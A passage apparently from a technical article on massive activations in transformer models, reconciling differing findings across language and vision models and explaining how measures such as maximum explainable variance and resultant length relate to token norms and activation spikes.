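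The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Shvetsov and colleagues did not measure the hidden state, where a plain block can write a massive activation without a spike in its down-projection input. The ratio of the largest range to the median is also higher for abrupt spikes than for gradual growth. If eleven layers of a model have a range of 10 and one has a range of 100, the ratio is 10. If the range instead grows steadily from 10 in the first layer to 120 in the twelfth, the largest value is higher but the ratio is only 1.8. Fahradyan and colleagues found gradual growth in ResNet18, and they also found that massive activations in a small vision transformer kept growing for a few layers after they first appeared.

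Training may also account for part of the difference. Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) found that some of the similar vision transformers they examined lacked massive activations, so a few vision models cannot represent all vision models.

Shvetsov and colleagues suggest that the spikes come from tokens with a special function, such as the first token of a text, and that vision models lack spikes because they lack such tokens. But standard vision transformers do have such a token, the classification token, which they add to the image patches and use to collect information about the whole image. Fahradyan and colleagues tracked this token in their small vision transformer and found massive activations there. The lack of early spikes in ViT-B/16 therefore needs another explanation.

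### Different causes with the same geometry

MEV can be high without a massive activation. Suppose 100 tokens all have a norm of 60 and a cosine of 0.98 with one shared direction. That direction accounts for at least 0.98², or 96%, of the total, the same share as in the example with one token of norm 3,000. An outlier dimension that is large at every token, as in BERT, could produce this pattern.

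Another of Yusupov and colleagues' measures can distinguish the two cases. Resultant length scales every token to length 1, averages the tokens and takes the norm of the average:

$$\mathrm{RL}=\Big\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}\Big\|$$

The resultant length is 0.1 with 100 perpendicular tokens, however large one of them becomes, and at least 0.98 with the shared direction. A high MEV with a low resultant length therefore suggests that a few tokens have large norms.

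A spike in these measures does not show that the tokens have massive activations, because none of the measures depends on how a vector's values are spread over the channels. Rotating all the vectors together changes that spread but leaves every singular value and every distance unchanged. For example, a token of norm 3,000 could have a single nonzero entry of 3,000, or entries of about 47 in each of 4,096 channels, and the maximum explainable variance (MEV) could be the same. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the individual entries.

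Tracking MEV in the hidden state from block to block can still help locate a cause. If MEV jumps after one block, and the jump disappears when the spike token is left out, that block is a candidate for the step-up block. The jump doesn't show whether the block needed its gate, because an ungated block that added the same vectors to the hidden state would produce the same jump.
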